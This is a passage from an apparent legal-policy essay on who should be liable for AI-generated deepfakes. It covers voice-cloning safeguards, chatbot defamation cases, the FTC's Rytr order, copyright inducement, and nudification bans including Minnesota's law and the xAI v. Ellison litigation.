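Suppose a court applies the test to a voice-cloning site that makes 100,000 clones a year. A consent check would cost $2 per clone, or $200,000 in total. If the check would prevent ten frauds of $40,000 each, it would save $400,000, and a site without one looks defective. But suppose the check would also turn away 5,000 lawful customers who would each have got $50 of value from a clone. That adds $250,000, bringing the total cost to $450,000, and the check is no longer worth it. The verdict can therefore depend on how much the court thinks a lost parody is worth, which can't be calculated from financial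 records.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues describe the safeguards that would make a generator safe enough:

- **Traceability.** When the output shows a real person, the company should be able to trace it to the user who made it, for example through a registered account or a watermark that identifies the user.
- **Non-identifiability.** The tool should limit users' ability to imitate identifiable people in dangerous contexts. For instance, it could make sexual images only from text, without letting users upload a photograph.
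- **Context.** These demands should depend on the danger. Nobody needs to trace a picture of an armchair shaped like an avocado.

A company that adopts suitable safeguards would generally escape liability even if a harmful fake got through, so the proposal is much milder than its language about dangerous products suggests. Some of these safeguards are already in commercial use. After people used its tool for misinformation, the video company Synthesia began watermarking each video with information about where and how it was made. It also keeps a record of every video.

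Traceability suits the four versions of the candidate's clip better than non-identifiability, because a tool that refuses to imitate real people would block the film dubbing along with the fraud. Recording who made each clip would allow all four versions, although the comedians would lose their anonymity.

#### The weak points

The proposal faces several legal obstacles, most of which Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues acknowledge. A leading summary of American product liability law defines a product as "tangible personal property", and software isn't tangible. Courts have begun to treat some apps as products anyway. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product, at least for claims about defects in the app itself. EU legislation already treats software as a product.

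The company will also say that a third party made the deepfake, so its own conduct didn't cause the harm. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues compare the company to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is liable when a child fires it. The comparison shows that another person's act doesn't always break the chain of causation. But plenty of people have honest reasons to sell voice cloning, unlike leaving a loaded gun in a playground. American gun makers are also an awkward model for liability, because a federal statute has shielded them since 2005 from most suits over crimes committed with their guns.

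The type of harm is another obstacle, because product liability law developed around physical injury and usually compensates distress only when it results from such an injury. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues reply that courts restrict claims for distress mainly to limit the number of claimants, and that a deepfake has an obvious victim, the person it shows. That reply doesn't help the mayoral campaign, because it lost money and American courts generally don't award product liability damages for purely financial loss.

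The attack advertisement is an even harder case. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues expect courts to find no duty of care for political deepfakes, because damage to democracy doesn't injure anyone in particular and political speech has strong protection. They hope that safeguards against sexual images will also reduce political fakes, since a company may build one system for both. But a company that sells only cloned voices has little reason to build safeguards against sexual images.

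The gap is largest for open-weight models. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest that a developer could meet its duty by releasing its code under a licence that forbids removing the safeguards. A fraudster will ignore the licence, but the researchers answer that altering the code takes some expertise, which would at least deter casual users.

#### Small companies that can't pay

Moving liability to the toolmaker doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, because a two-person start-up may not have the money to pay damages either. The choice between negligence and strict liability then matters. Under strict liability, a company is liable for any harm its product causes, even if it was careful.

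Suppose a start-up has $100,000, and victims of its customers always sue. Without a consent check, it faces a 10 percent chance each year that its customers will do $1 million of damage. A check costing $8,000 would lower the chance to 4 percent. That would prevent $60,000 of expected harm, so the start-up ought to install it.

| | Expected payment without the check | Expected payment with it | What the check saves the company |
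|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 | 4% × $100,000 = $4,000 | $6,000 |
| Negligence | 10% × $100,000 = $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |

Under strict liability, the company won't spend $8,000 on the check, because doing so would save it only $6,000. Under negligence it will, because taking reasonable care frees it from all liability. But a start-up with only $50,000 would skip the check even under negligence, because it would save just $5,000.

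A legislature could require toolmakers to carry liability insurance, which would make more money available to victims. Companies with few assets tend to buy too little insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium covers losses that their victims would otherwise bear. But compulsory insurance would also burden a graduate student who maintains a free voice tool and earns nothing from it.

### When a chatbot tells the lie

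Courts have said the most about developers' responsibility in cases where the model made something up. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied with an invented accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money. Riehl worked out within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company without a trial.

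The judge gave three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. One reason, according to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025), is that ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information on a lawsuit so recent. Second, Walters couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

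The ruling on fault matters most for toolmakers. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would "take care not to unleash a system" that makes up falsehoods about people. The judge replied that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, anyone running a large language model would be liable for every error, however careful they were. Walters needed to show what a reasonable company would have done differently, but he offered no evidence of that.

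A better-prepared claimant could try to fill that gap. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was so weak that it gives only limited guidance. He also notes that judging OpenAI by industry practice is a problem because OpenAI is big enough to set that practice. It will probably always meet the standard, while smaller companies may not.

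The judge's reliance on warnings may not last. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects people to check chatbots' answers less as they trust them more, whatever the disclaimers say. Warnings would help a voice-cloning company even less. Riehl used the tool and read its output, so he saw the warnings. When someone clones the candidate's voice, the user already knows the clip is false, and the clerk who hears it never sees the website's terms of use.

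The next major case, Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), has gone further. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbot Bard spread false sexual assault accusations against him, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. On 24 July, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the suit, saying that it opened "a new frontier for defamation law", as Claims Journal (2026) reports. Google hasn't lost the case, and Volokh and Bambauer describe Delaware's rules for getting past this stage as unusually permissive.

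Starbuck had already sued Meta over its chatbot. Meta settled in August 2025 and hired him as an adviser on political bias, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. He is seeking $15 million from Google. As of late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Settlements like Meta's show that a lawsuit can win concessions from a company without a judgment, but they don't establish what the law requires of other developers.

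### The Rytr order

The FTC tested a broader theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service with 43 templates for things like emails, blogs and story plots. One was called "Testimonial & Review". For $29 a month, a customer on the unlimited plan could type in a few keywords and get as many reviews as she liked. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive people, a theory that goes back to a 1922 case about falsely labelled underwear. Rytr settled, and that December the FTC voted three to two to approve a final order barring the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

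A year later, on 22 December 2025, the FTC set the order aside. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to review old orders that burdened AI innovation, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first time it acted on that instruction. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says that the original complaint never described a violation. It lists three situations in which an agency can hold a supplier responsible for a customer's deception:

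1. The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they pass on to consumers.
2. The product is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

The FTC concluded that Rytr fitted none of them. Rytr had made no false claims, and an honest customer could use the tool to draft an honest review. Its records showed that some users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published any of them, let alone that Rytr knew about it.

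Most of this reasoning comes from *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). Ferguson had become the agency's chairman by the time it changed course. He wrote in the dissent that the case against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and word processors. He also saw a threat to free speech, since the same theory would let the government ban Photoshop because somebody had used it to fake a celebrity endorsement.

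The comparison with pencils leaves out the most troubling allegation, that Rytr's tool added specific details the customer had never supplied. If someone types "dog shampoo" and gets back a paragraph about how her spaniel stopped scratching within two days, the tool has produced a lie that she would have had to make up herself with a pencil. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the original order and described the service as "designed to create unlimited reviews based on limited input". Ferguson answers that customers can correct a first draft. Some surely do, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for one customer to need a thousand reviews.

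Still, the agency brought a weak case. If investigators had traced a few hundred of those reviews to a shopping site, the agency could have argued that Rytr had reason to know what its heaviest users were doing. No court ruled on the theory. The commission voted 2–0 to drop the order, carrying out a presidential policy, and a later commission could take a different view.

The FTC's 2024 proposal to make toolmakers liable for impersonation is narrower. The agency's first draft of the impersonation rule would have made companies liable for providing the means to impersonate a business or a government body. The agency removed that provision after commenters warned that it would punish companies that didn't know what their customers were doing. The 2024 proposal would make a supplier liable only if it "knew or had reason to know" that someone would use its product for impersonation.

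### From video recorders to file sharing

The same argument arose in copyright law decades earlier, and Ferguson relies on the two leading cases. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy television programmes. The Supreme Court held that selling the recorder didn't infringe copyright as long as it was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and that recording a programme to watch later was one such use. A general voice-cloning tool would easily pass a similar test, since people use such tools to dub films and to replace voices lost to illness.

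*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music and films without permission. It too had lawful uses, but this time the copyright owners won. The companies that distributed the software had tried to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service known for illegal copying. They had made no effort to filter out copyrighted files, and their advertising income rose as people used the software more. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement is liable for the infringement that results, a rule known as inducement. It added that a failure to filter wouldn't have been enough without other evidence of intent.

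That last point distinguishes inducement from the proposal of Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues, under which a missing safeguard can be enough for liability. An inducement rule for synthetic media would make a company liable for promoting its tool as a way to deceive people, but not merely because the tool could deceive. A company would be liable if it advertised a voice "your grandmother won't know isn't you", or if its support staff taught customers how to get past a bank's voice check. A company that advertised to audiobook publishers would not be liable, even if a fraudster signed up.

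The main standards treat the same voice-cloning company differently, depending on what it did.

| What the company did | Negligence or design defect | Knowledge | Inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a good consent check, which a fraudster got round | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Had no consent check | Possibly liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Left an account open after ten complaints about fraud | Probably liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
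| Advertised the tool as a way to fool people | Probably liable | Possibly liable | Liable |

People who want to leave generation unregulated should find inducement the easiest standard to accept. It depends on what a company says and does about deception, so the company can avoid liability by being honest about its product, without redesigning it. The idea is also fairly familiar outside copyright, since American tort law already holds people responsible for knowingly giving substantial help or encouragement to someone else's wrong. But *Grokster* interprets copyright law, so a legislature or a court would have to extend its rule to fraud and impersonation.

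The rule would leave many victims with nobody to sue. The record of Kramer's case, for example, contains no evidence that ElevenLabs encouraged anyone to fake political calls. Dishonest companies can also disguise their intent by labelling a product "for entertainment only" when everyone understands its real purpose. Courts would then have to infer intent from private emails, customer lists and the way the company makes its money, as they did with Grokster. And a company that openly sells tools for deception may be as hard to find, or as poor, as its customers. Grokster shut down within five months of losing its case, but people went on sharing films with other software.

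Adding the knowledge standard would cover some cases that inducement misses, such as the account left open after ten complaints. Closing that account wouldn't affect the comedian. Together, the two standards would cover the worst companies. The harder disagreement is over companies that were careless but didn't know of any particular fraud, which neither standard would cover.

### Would developers refuse too much?

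The usual objection to developer liability is that companies would block lawful uses to protect themselves. Suppose a site earns $1 per clip, and one clip in 10,000 leads to a $40,000 fraud. If the site had to pay for every fraud, each clip would cost it $4 on average. It could charge more, but it might find it cheaper to refuse every request to imitate a politician, including those from comedians. Audiences would then miss the comedians' sketches, though the site would lose only a few dollars. Because the site would pay for the harm but receive only a small part of the benefit, it would refuse too often.

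Something like this has happened before. In 2018, Congress voted to remove some of Section 230's protection from websites that facilitate prostitution or sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section, though most of the people advertising there were presumably just looking for a date.

Supporters of liability can fairly reply to the arithmetic that the $4 is a real cost, which fraud victims now pay. The objection is also strongest against strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable precautions has no reason to refuse a sketch as well, and under inducement liability it is responsible only for its own conduct. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues would give companies a list of safeguards and protect those that adopt it.

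The reply depends on companies knowing in advance what counts as reasonable. If they have to wait for a jury to tell them, cautious ones will refuse more requests than the law requires. A statute could reduce the uncertainty by listing the precautions that suffice, such as a consent check, account records and a prompt answer to complaints. Ball would object that such a list may soon be out of date, and that small developers would still have to pay to comply.

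Even a company that is sure to win has to pay for its defence. Goldman counted at least six lawyers from three firms defending OpenAI in *Walters*, where the claimant admitted he had lost nothing. OpenAI can afford that, but a two-person start-up might settle or take down its tool. Clear safeguards would help such a company most if they let a judge dismiss a hopeless claim at the start, before the legal bills exceeded what the company could pay.

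## Intimate images and bans on the tools that make them

Suppose instead of cloning the mayoral candidate's voice, a man uploads her campaign portrait to a nudification tool, software that turns a picture of a real person into a realistic nude or sexual image. He prints "MADE WITH AI" across the result and posts it. The picture deceives nobody, so she can't sue for fraud and would struggle to sue for defamation. Minnesota's election deepfake law probably doesn't apply either, because a reasonable viewer who reads the label won't believe she posed. In the EU, the label may also satisfy Article 50. But her colleagues, her opponents and perhaps her children have still seen what looks like her naked body, even if they know software made the picture.

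The main wrong in a fake intimate image is that the woman shown didn't consent to it, and a rule against deception doesn't cover that. Deception can add to the injury, for example if an employer believes the image is real.

The injury may also begin before anyone shares the picture. In February 2026, three women told Minnesota legislators about a man they knew and trusted who had used AI to make pornographic images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, missed two months of work and went into debt, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). CNBC reported in 2025 that the man had apparently committed no crime, since the women were adults and he hadn't distributed the images.

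It is harder to say whether a picture injures someone who never learns of it. Few people would outlaw imagining a colleague naked, or sketching her badly in a notebook. Minnesota argues that the image injures a person's dignity as soon as software makes it. But a more modest argument is enough to justify some kind of rule. Once a photorealistic file exists, the woman in it depends on its owner's discretion and the security of his phone, a risk she never agreed to.

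### Rules on sharing

American law mostly deals with these images after someone publishes them. Fortune (2026) notes that state and federal laws on sexual deepfakes typically penalise people who use the tools, not those who make them. The main federal statute is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025.

The first part makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person hadn't voluntarily exposed in public what the image depicts, that what it depicts isn't a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a child.

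The second part has applied since 19 May 2026. Platforms that mainly carry users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The FTC enforces these duties. The candidate would have to sign the request, say where the image is, and state in good faith that she didn't consent to it. She wouldn't have to know who posted it or go to court.

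California's similar 72-hour deadline for election deepfakes failed in court because of Section 230. The federal deadline avoids that problem because Congress can make an exception to its own statute, but it may have others. The TAKE IT DOWN Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and, unlike copyright law, gives people no formal way to contest a removal. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to grant doubtful requests. Someone could use the procedure to remove a newsworthy photograph, such as one of a politician at a nude protest.

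The DEFIANCE Act would add a right to sue. The Senate passed it without opposition in January 2026, but the House doesn't appear to have passed it. The bill would let the person shown in a sexual forgery claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the forgery is connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault. It would apply to people who disclose a forgery or make one intending to disclose it.

The DEFIANCE Act covers a realistic forgery even if a label or the context shows that it is fake, so the words printed across the candidate's picture wouldn't exempt it. The TAKE IT DOWN Act instead defines a forgery as an image that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, couldn't distinguish from an authentic one. A defendant could argue that a large enough label makes the difference obvious. Congress presumably wanted to exclude cartoons, but a realism test can make deception a condition of liability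 again.

Rules on use can also apply before anyone shares an image. In England and Wales, it has been an offence since February 2026 to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The law covers people who keep the images to themselves, but not the makers of the tools. A victim who finds the images can go to the police, but most images that are kept private are presumably never discovered.

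Identifying the culprit is a problem even when the pictures are public. According to evidence submitted to the Minnesota legislature, more than half of victims don't know who targeted them. These victims can't use a right to claim $150,000 from the culprit unless they find out who it is.

### What happened with Grok

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI let X users edit pictures with one click using its chatbot, Grok. Users replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok often posted the results in the same public thread.

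The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online abuse. It estimated that Grok produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Sexualised images made up about 65 percent of the images the tool created, which implies a total of around 4.6 million. RAINN, an organisation against sexual violence, presented the estimate to Minnesota's legislators, and it later appeared in a federal court order.

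The group extrapolated the 3 million figure from a sample and counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so it isn't a count of nudes or of people who objected. Many of the bikini pictures wouldn't be "intimate" under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers sexual conduct and uncovered private parts. But even if only a tenth of the images were unlawful, that would be 300,000 in 11 days.

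Removal after a complaint can't keep up with production on that scale. Platforms now have 48 hours to answer a removal request, though this duty wasn't yet in force in January. At the same pace, Grok would have made almost 550,000 more sexualised images in that time. The company's own figures give some idea of the volume of abuse. In its complaint against Minnesota, it says that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and that 244 arrests followed.

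#### Content and capability

Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* argues that when a platform's own model makes the images, removing posts and suspending users deals only with the symptoms, and that regulators should control what the model can produce. Rules for platforms assume that users make the content and the platform supplies a neutral capability, such as hosting or search, so regulators can act on the content by having a post removed. But with Grok built into X, the company's own model makes the picture in response to a few words from the user.

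It adds that regulators moved quickly because nobody had to be convinced that sexual images of children or of unwilling adults are harmful. French prosecutors opened an investigation, and the British regulator Ofcom used the existing Online Safety Act. X responded by blocking certain prompts in some countries. Just Security considers this inadequate because someone in another country can still make a picture of a British woman and send it to her neighbours within minutes.

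The argument is convincing about Grok, but the essay extends it to models that can imitate specific people or write malware. The same 30 seconds of cloned voice can be used for fraud or for film dubbing the speaker agreed to, so the distinction between what a tool can do and how someone uses it still matters. It matters much less for sexual images, because a request to undress a stranger in a photograph already includes most of the information needed to judge it.

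The Grok episode also doesn't show that regulators have to control the model itself. X ran Grok on its own servers, so it could have refused requests, checked uploads or removed the editing button without retraining the model.

#### How companies' choices shape abuse

A developer's main chance to prevent misuse of a downloadable model comes before release. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), by Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, studied how developers' choices before release affect the supply of sexual deepfakes. The researchers found that a small number of image models had enabled most of the earlier abuse. Their developers had trained them on web data that included pornography, released the parameters openly and added too few safeguards. By 2025 the same pattern was appearing in video, where a few open-weight models had become the dominant tools for making realistic sexual videos of people without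 their consent.

Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who release such models without filtering the training data or adding safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced. They say much the same about sites that host versions adapted for sexual deepfakes. They accept that no safeguard on an open-weight model is perfect.

The study shows which tools abusers chose, but not how many would have given up if those tools had been worse. Some would have moved to the next best model. Still, if abusers could easily adapt any model, so many of them would have less reason to use the same few. Convenience seems to matter, which supports the view that an imperfect barrier can stop a good share of people.

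### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota was the first state to ban nudification technology outright, although Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at its operators, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The governor signed the ban on 7 May 2026 and it took effect on 1 August. Legislators in the two chambers voted 197 to 1 for it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

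The text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, defines "nudify" by two conditions:

1. Someone alters or generates an image or video so that it depicts an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable individual did not.
2. The result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that individual.

Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user access, download or use it to do this, and must not do it for a user. Advertising such a service is also illegal. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can sue for up to three times actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

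The ban applies whether or not the company knew what the user was doing, and it has no exception for consent. Its definition of "intimate part" comes from an older Minnesota law on sexual offences and includes the inner thigh, the buttocks and the breast. Taken literally, the ban could therefore apply to a clothing shop whose website shows a customer how she would look in a swimsuit, even though she uploaded the photograph herself.

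#### The exemption for human skill

Minnesota's ban doesn't apply to software that requires a user's "technical skill" to nudify an image. Under the statute's definition, the person who directs, shapes or controls the output must apply substantial technological or artistic skill and judgement of their own. The state gives Photoshop as an example of software that people may still use.

The exemption makes more sense as a limit on scale than as a judgment about harm, since a woman is just as humiliated by a fake nude that a man spent an evening making in Photoshop. Few people can make a convincing one by hand, and each takes them time, while a twelve-year-old with a nudification app can target a whole class between lessons. The exemption also protects illustrators and the makers of ordinary editing software from liability.

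The boundary will be difficult to apply. Editing programs increasingly include functions that fill in part of a picture from a written request, so a company may be exempt for one function and liable for another in the same program. The exemption depends on whether the tool *requires* skill, so a user's hour of refining prompts wouldn't help a company whose tool produces the same result from three words. It is also unclear how the ban applies to open-weight models. Installing one can take technical knowledge, but the definition concerns skill in controlling the picture, and anyone can type the request once the model is running.

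The realism condition may create another gap. In a case about Minnesota's election deepfake law, the Eighth Circuit held that clearly labelled parody fell outside a definition based on what a reasonable person would believe. A nudification site could label every picture "AI-generated" and argue that its pictures fall outside the definition too. Minnesota would answer that the body still looks like that of the woman pictured, and that the legislature wasn't trying to prevent deception. Its case would be stronger if the nudification statute, like the DEFIANCE Act, made labels irrelevant.

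### The EU's ban

The EU has also gone beyond its marking and disclosure rules. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Nobody may market a system made for that purpose or one that lacks reasonable safety measures to prevent such material, and deployers may not use a system to make it.

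The "reasonable safety measures" test matters most for general tools like Grok. The provider doesn't have to prevent all misuse, but it can't ignore misuse it should expect. The test is close to the negligence standard Miotti and Wasil proposed for deepfakes in general.

The Act's exemption for personal use narrows the third part. A schoolboy who uses AI at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude isn't a deployer under the Act. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making sexual deepfakes and then sharing them with the public, but it doesn't require them to punish someone who keeps the picture to himself.

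The two bans and the American law on sharing divide the work differently:

| | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Minnesota's ban | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Publishers and platforms | Whoever owns or controls the service | Providers and deployers |
| When liability arises | On publication, or when a platform ignores a valid request | When a user can nudify a picture with the service | When a provider markets a system for the purpose or without reasonable safeguards, or a deployer makes an image |
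| Is consent a defence? | Yes, for adults | No | Yes, for adults |
| Must the company be careless? | A platform must miss the deadline | No | Yes, unless it built the system for the purpose |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, or three for images of children; fines for platforms | $500,000 per use, plus damages | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | On hold | In force for three days |

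### X.AI v. Ellison

On 27 July 2026, five days before Minnesota's ban took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison. The case is an unusually direct test of whether the law should regulate the tool or what people do with its output. Both sides accept that nonconsensual sexual images do serious harm, and xAI says it forbids them itself, but they disagree about where the law may intervene.

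#### What xAI argues

xAI relies on the First Amendment. It says the ban restricts speech because of its content, since a picture is lawful or unlawful depending on what it shows, so strict scrutiny should apply. It also calls the ban overbroad, which in free-speech law means that it forbids a substantial amount of protected expression along with the rest. The ban has no exception for political, scientific, journalistic, artistic, medical or religious material. One of xAI's examples is a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman.

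The company adds that less restrictive laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act and Minnesota's own statute on sexual deepfakes, already apply to people who spread the images. It also objects that a company with strict rules would still be liable whenever a user got round them. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the federal Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August. The department took no position on whether to block the ban, but argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

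xAI isn't alone in its concerns about speech. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, two groups that defend free speech, thought some of the ban's wording went too far, according to Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*.

#### What Minnesota argues

Minnesota first responds that the ban regulates conduct, not speech, because it governs whether a tool may have a certain function and whether a company may offer it. The state compares this to selling lock picks, which isn't speech even if the buyer plans to break into a bookshop. Courts have also treated some computer code as functional, including code for printing guns and decrypting films. If the ban restricts speech only incidentally, it has to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

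The state also says xAI can't speak for its users, because the company prohibits the same conduct as the ban and has sued people for it.

Minnesota answers the overbreadth objection by arguing that people can still express the same things by other means. A satirist can make the shirtless strongman in Photoshop, and an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. The state adds that the realism condition keeps parody outside the ban entirely.

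Minnesota's most important argument for the wider debate is that the existing laws on sharing are inadequate. A removal request works only if someone sees the image and the platform has a process for removing it. A prosecution works only if the offender is a human whom the police can identify and the state can reach. Neither helps if the picture circulates in a private group, or if the user is anonymous and abroad. Minnesota compares such laws to setting out buckets in a flooding room without stopping the leak. It also borrows the reasoning of the file-sharing case *Grokster* that suing a distributor may be the only practical course when there are too many individual wrongdoers.

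#### Which arguments are stronger

Minnesota's conduct argument is weaker than the state suggests. Deciding whether a tool has broken the ban requires looking at what its pictures show. A state could also describe a law against cameras that can photograph police officers as regulating a function, and courts would surely ask why the legislature wanted to ban that function. Minnesota replies that a law can require someone to look at an image without being content-based, and that the ban's purpose is to prevent harm, not to suppress an idea. That reply is reasonable, since the ban applies equally to all politicians and opinions, unlike California's election law. But because lock picks don't produce pictures, comparing the tools to them doesn't prove that the ban is content-neutral.

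Minnesota has a better chance of surviving strict scrutiny than most states would. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), its supreme court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent, although the state cites the case to show that such images have no constitutional protection. The Eighth Circuit also applied strict scrutiny in *United States v. Anderson* (2014), and upheld the conviction of a man who had put a girl's face onto a picture of adults having sex and sent it to her. Both cases involved sharing images, however, and neither involved a software maker.

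The weakest point in Minnesota's case is its claim that existing laws have failed. The federal removal duty began on 19 May 2026, twelve days after the governor signed the ban, so the January flood of images is little evidence of how well that duty works. Minnesota can still argue that removal requests can't help some people, such as women who don't know that pictures of them exist.

Strict scrutiny would require the court to consider milder rules on the tool as well as rules on sharing. The EU's milder ban, for example, allows images made with consent and protects a provider that takes reasonable precautions. Minnesota would have to explain why it needed to punish a careful company, or the shop with the swimsuits. If it couldn't, the state could lose without the court deciding that the law can't regulate generation.

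#### What the courts have decided

The courts haven't yet decided any of this. On 31 July, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban for its first few weeks because xAI had asked only three days before it took effect. On 4 September, he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement until the lawsuit ended. He held that xAI hadn't shown irreparable harm, partly because it had waited nearly three months to sue, and that the public interest favoured the state "steeply". AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

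xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit granted an injunction that put the ban on hold during the appeal, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. CBS Minnesota described the order as one sentence long, with no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The appeal appears to be undecided.

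Judges normally grant this kind of injunction only when they think the party asking for it has a serious case. But they also weigh the harm to each side, and one sentence isn't enough to tell how much each consideration counted. In February, the same court had refused an injunction against Minnesota's election deepfake law because one challenger had waited sixteen months. It evidently didn't think xAI's shorter delay ruled out relief. Neither the September ruling nor the October order is a finding on whether the ban is constitutional.

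### Whether a narrow ban avoids the usual objections

The usual objection to capability rules, that the toolmaker can't tell harmful uses from innocent ones, is weak for tools that undress people in photographs. When someone asks for a nude image of a woman in a photograph, the main thing the company doesn't know is whether she agreed, and it can try to find out. It could accept only pictures of the account holder and compare them with a live picture from her phone's camera. Yet RAINN cited a study in which fewer than half of nudification apps asked about consent. Most innocent uses, such as satire and the swimsuit shop, don't need a photorealistic nude of someone who hasn't agreed to it.

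Even people who favour rules on use should find it fairly easy to accept a ban on apps that only make fake intimate images. Some advertise with slogans such as "Undress Any Girl You Want". A company that does this has declared what its product is for, so an inducement rule would probably cover it too.

General image tools are a harder case because a model that can edit portraits and has learned what bodies look like can combine the two to nudify a photo. Engineers can't remove that ability as a separate part, so in practice a company "disables" it by screening requests, uploads and results. Minnesota emphasizes xAI's statement that it can turn the feature off selectively, but xAI has also sued users for evading its blocks, so its screening is imperfect.

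The same filter failures could lead to very different penalties in Minnesota and the EU. Suppose users make a million attempts a year to nudify pictures, and a company's filters stop 99.99 percent of them. The remaining 100 pictures could cost the company up to $50 million in penalties in Minnesota, though a court could set a much lower sum. In the EU it might owe nothing, because filters that good would probably count as reasonable. Under Minnesota's rule, a company may therefore prefer to stop offering any picture editing in the state. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for users there, which would also block harmless edits such as restoring a family photograph.

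Open-weight models limit what either ban can achieve. A man who already has a suitable model on his computer can keep using it, and neither ban makes him liable if he acts on his own behalf, so rules on making and sharing images are still needed. But a ban still protects some women, because some would-be abusers lack the patience to install a model. It can also make hosting sites withdraw the versions built for abuse. Developers can filter pornography out of the training data before they release a model. Someone could still train the model on pornography afterwards, but that takes extra work.

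Small developers face the same problem here as under other advance rules, since a graduate student who releases a free image model can't pay $500,000. A duty to take reasonable measures would be less harsh on her than strict liability. For a small model, those measures might include filtering the training data and refusing to host adapted versions made for sexual deepfakes.

These answers don't transfer well to the voice-cloning tool. A ban on cloning a real person's voice without consent would stop the fraudulent call and the attack advertisement, but also the puppet sketch, which harms nobody and is strongly protected by free-speech law. Lack of consent is usually enough to make a nudified picture harmful, but it often isn't enough to make a cloned voice harmful, so the law still has to depend on who heard the clip and what they believed.

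## Whether the approach carries over to more dangerous capabilities

A nudified picture can harm a woman even if nobody believes it is real. Some other uses of AI depend even less on belief. For example, software can break into a hospital's network without having to persuade anyone.

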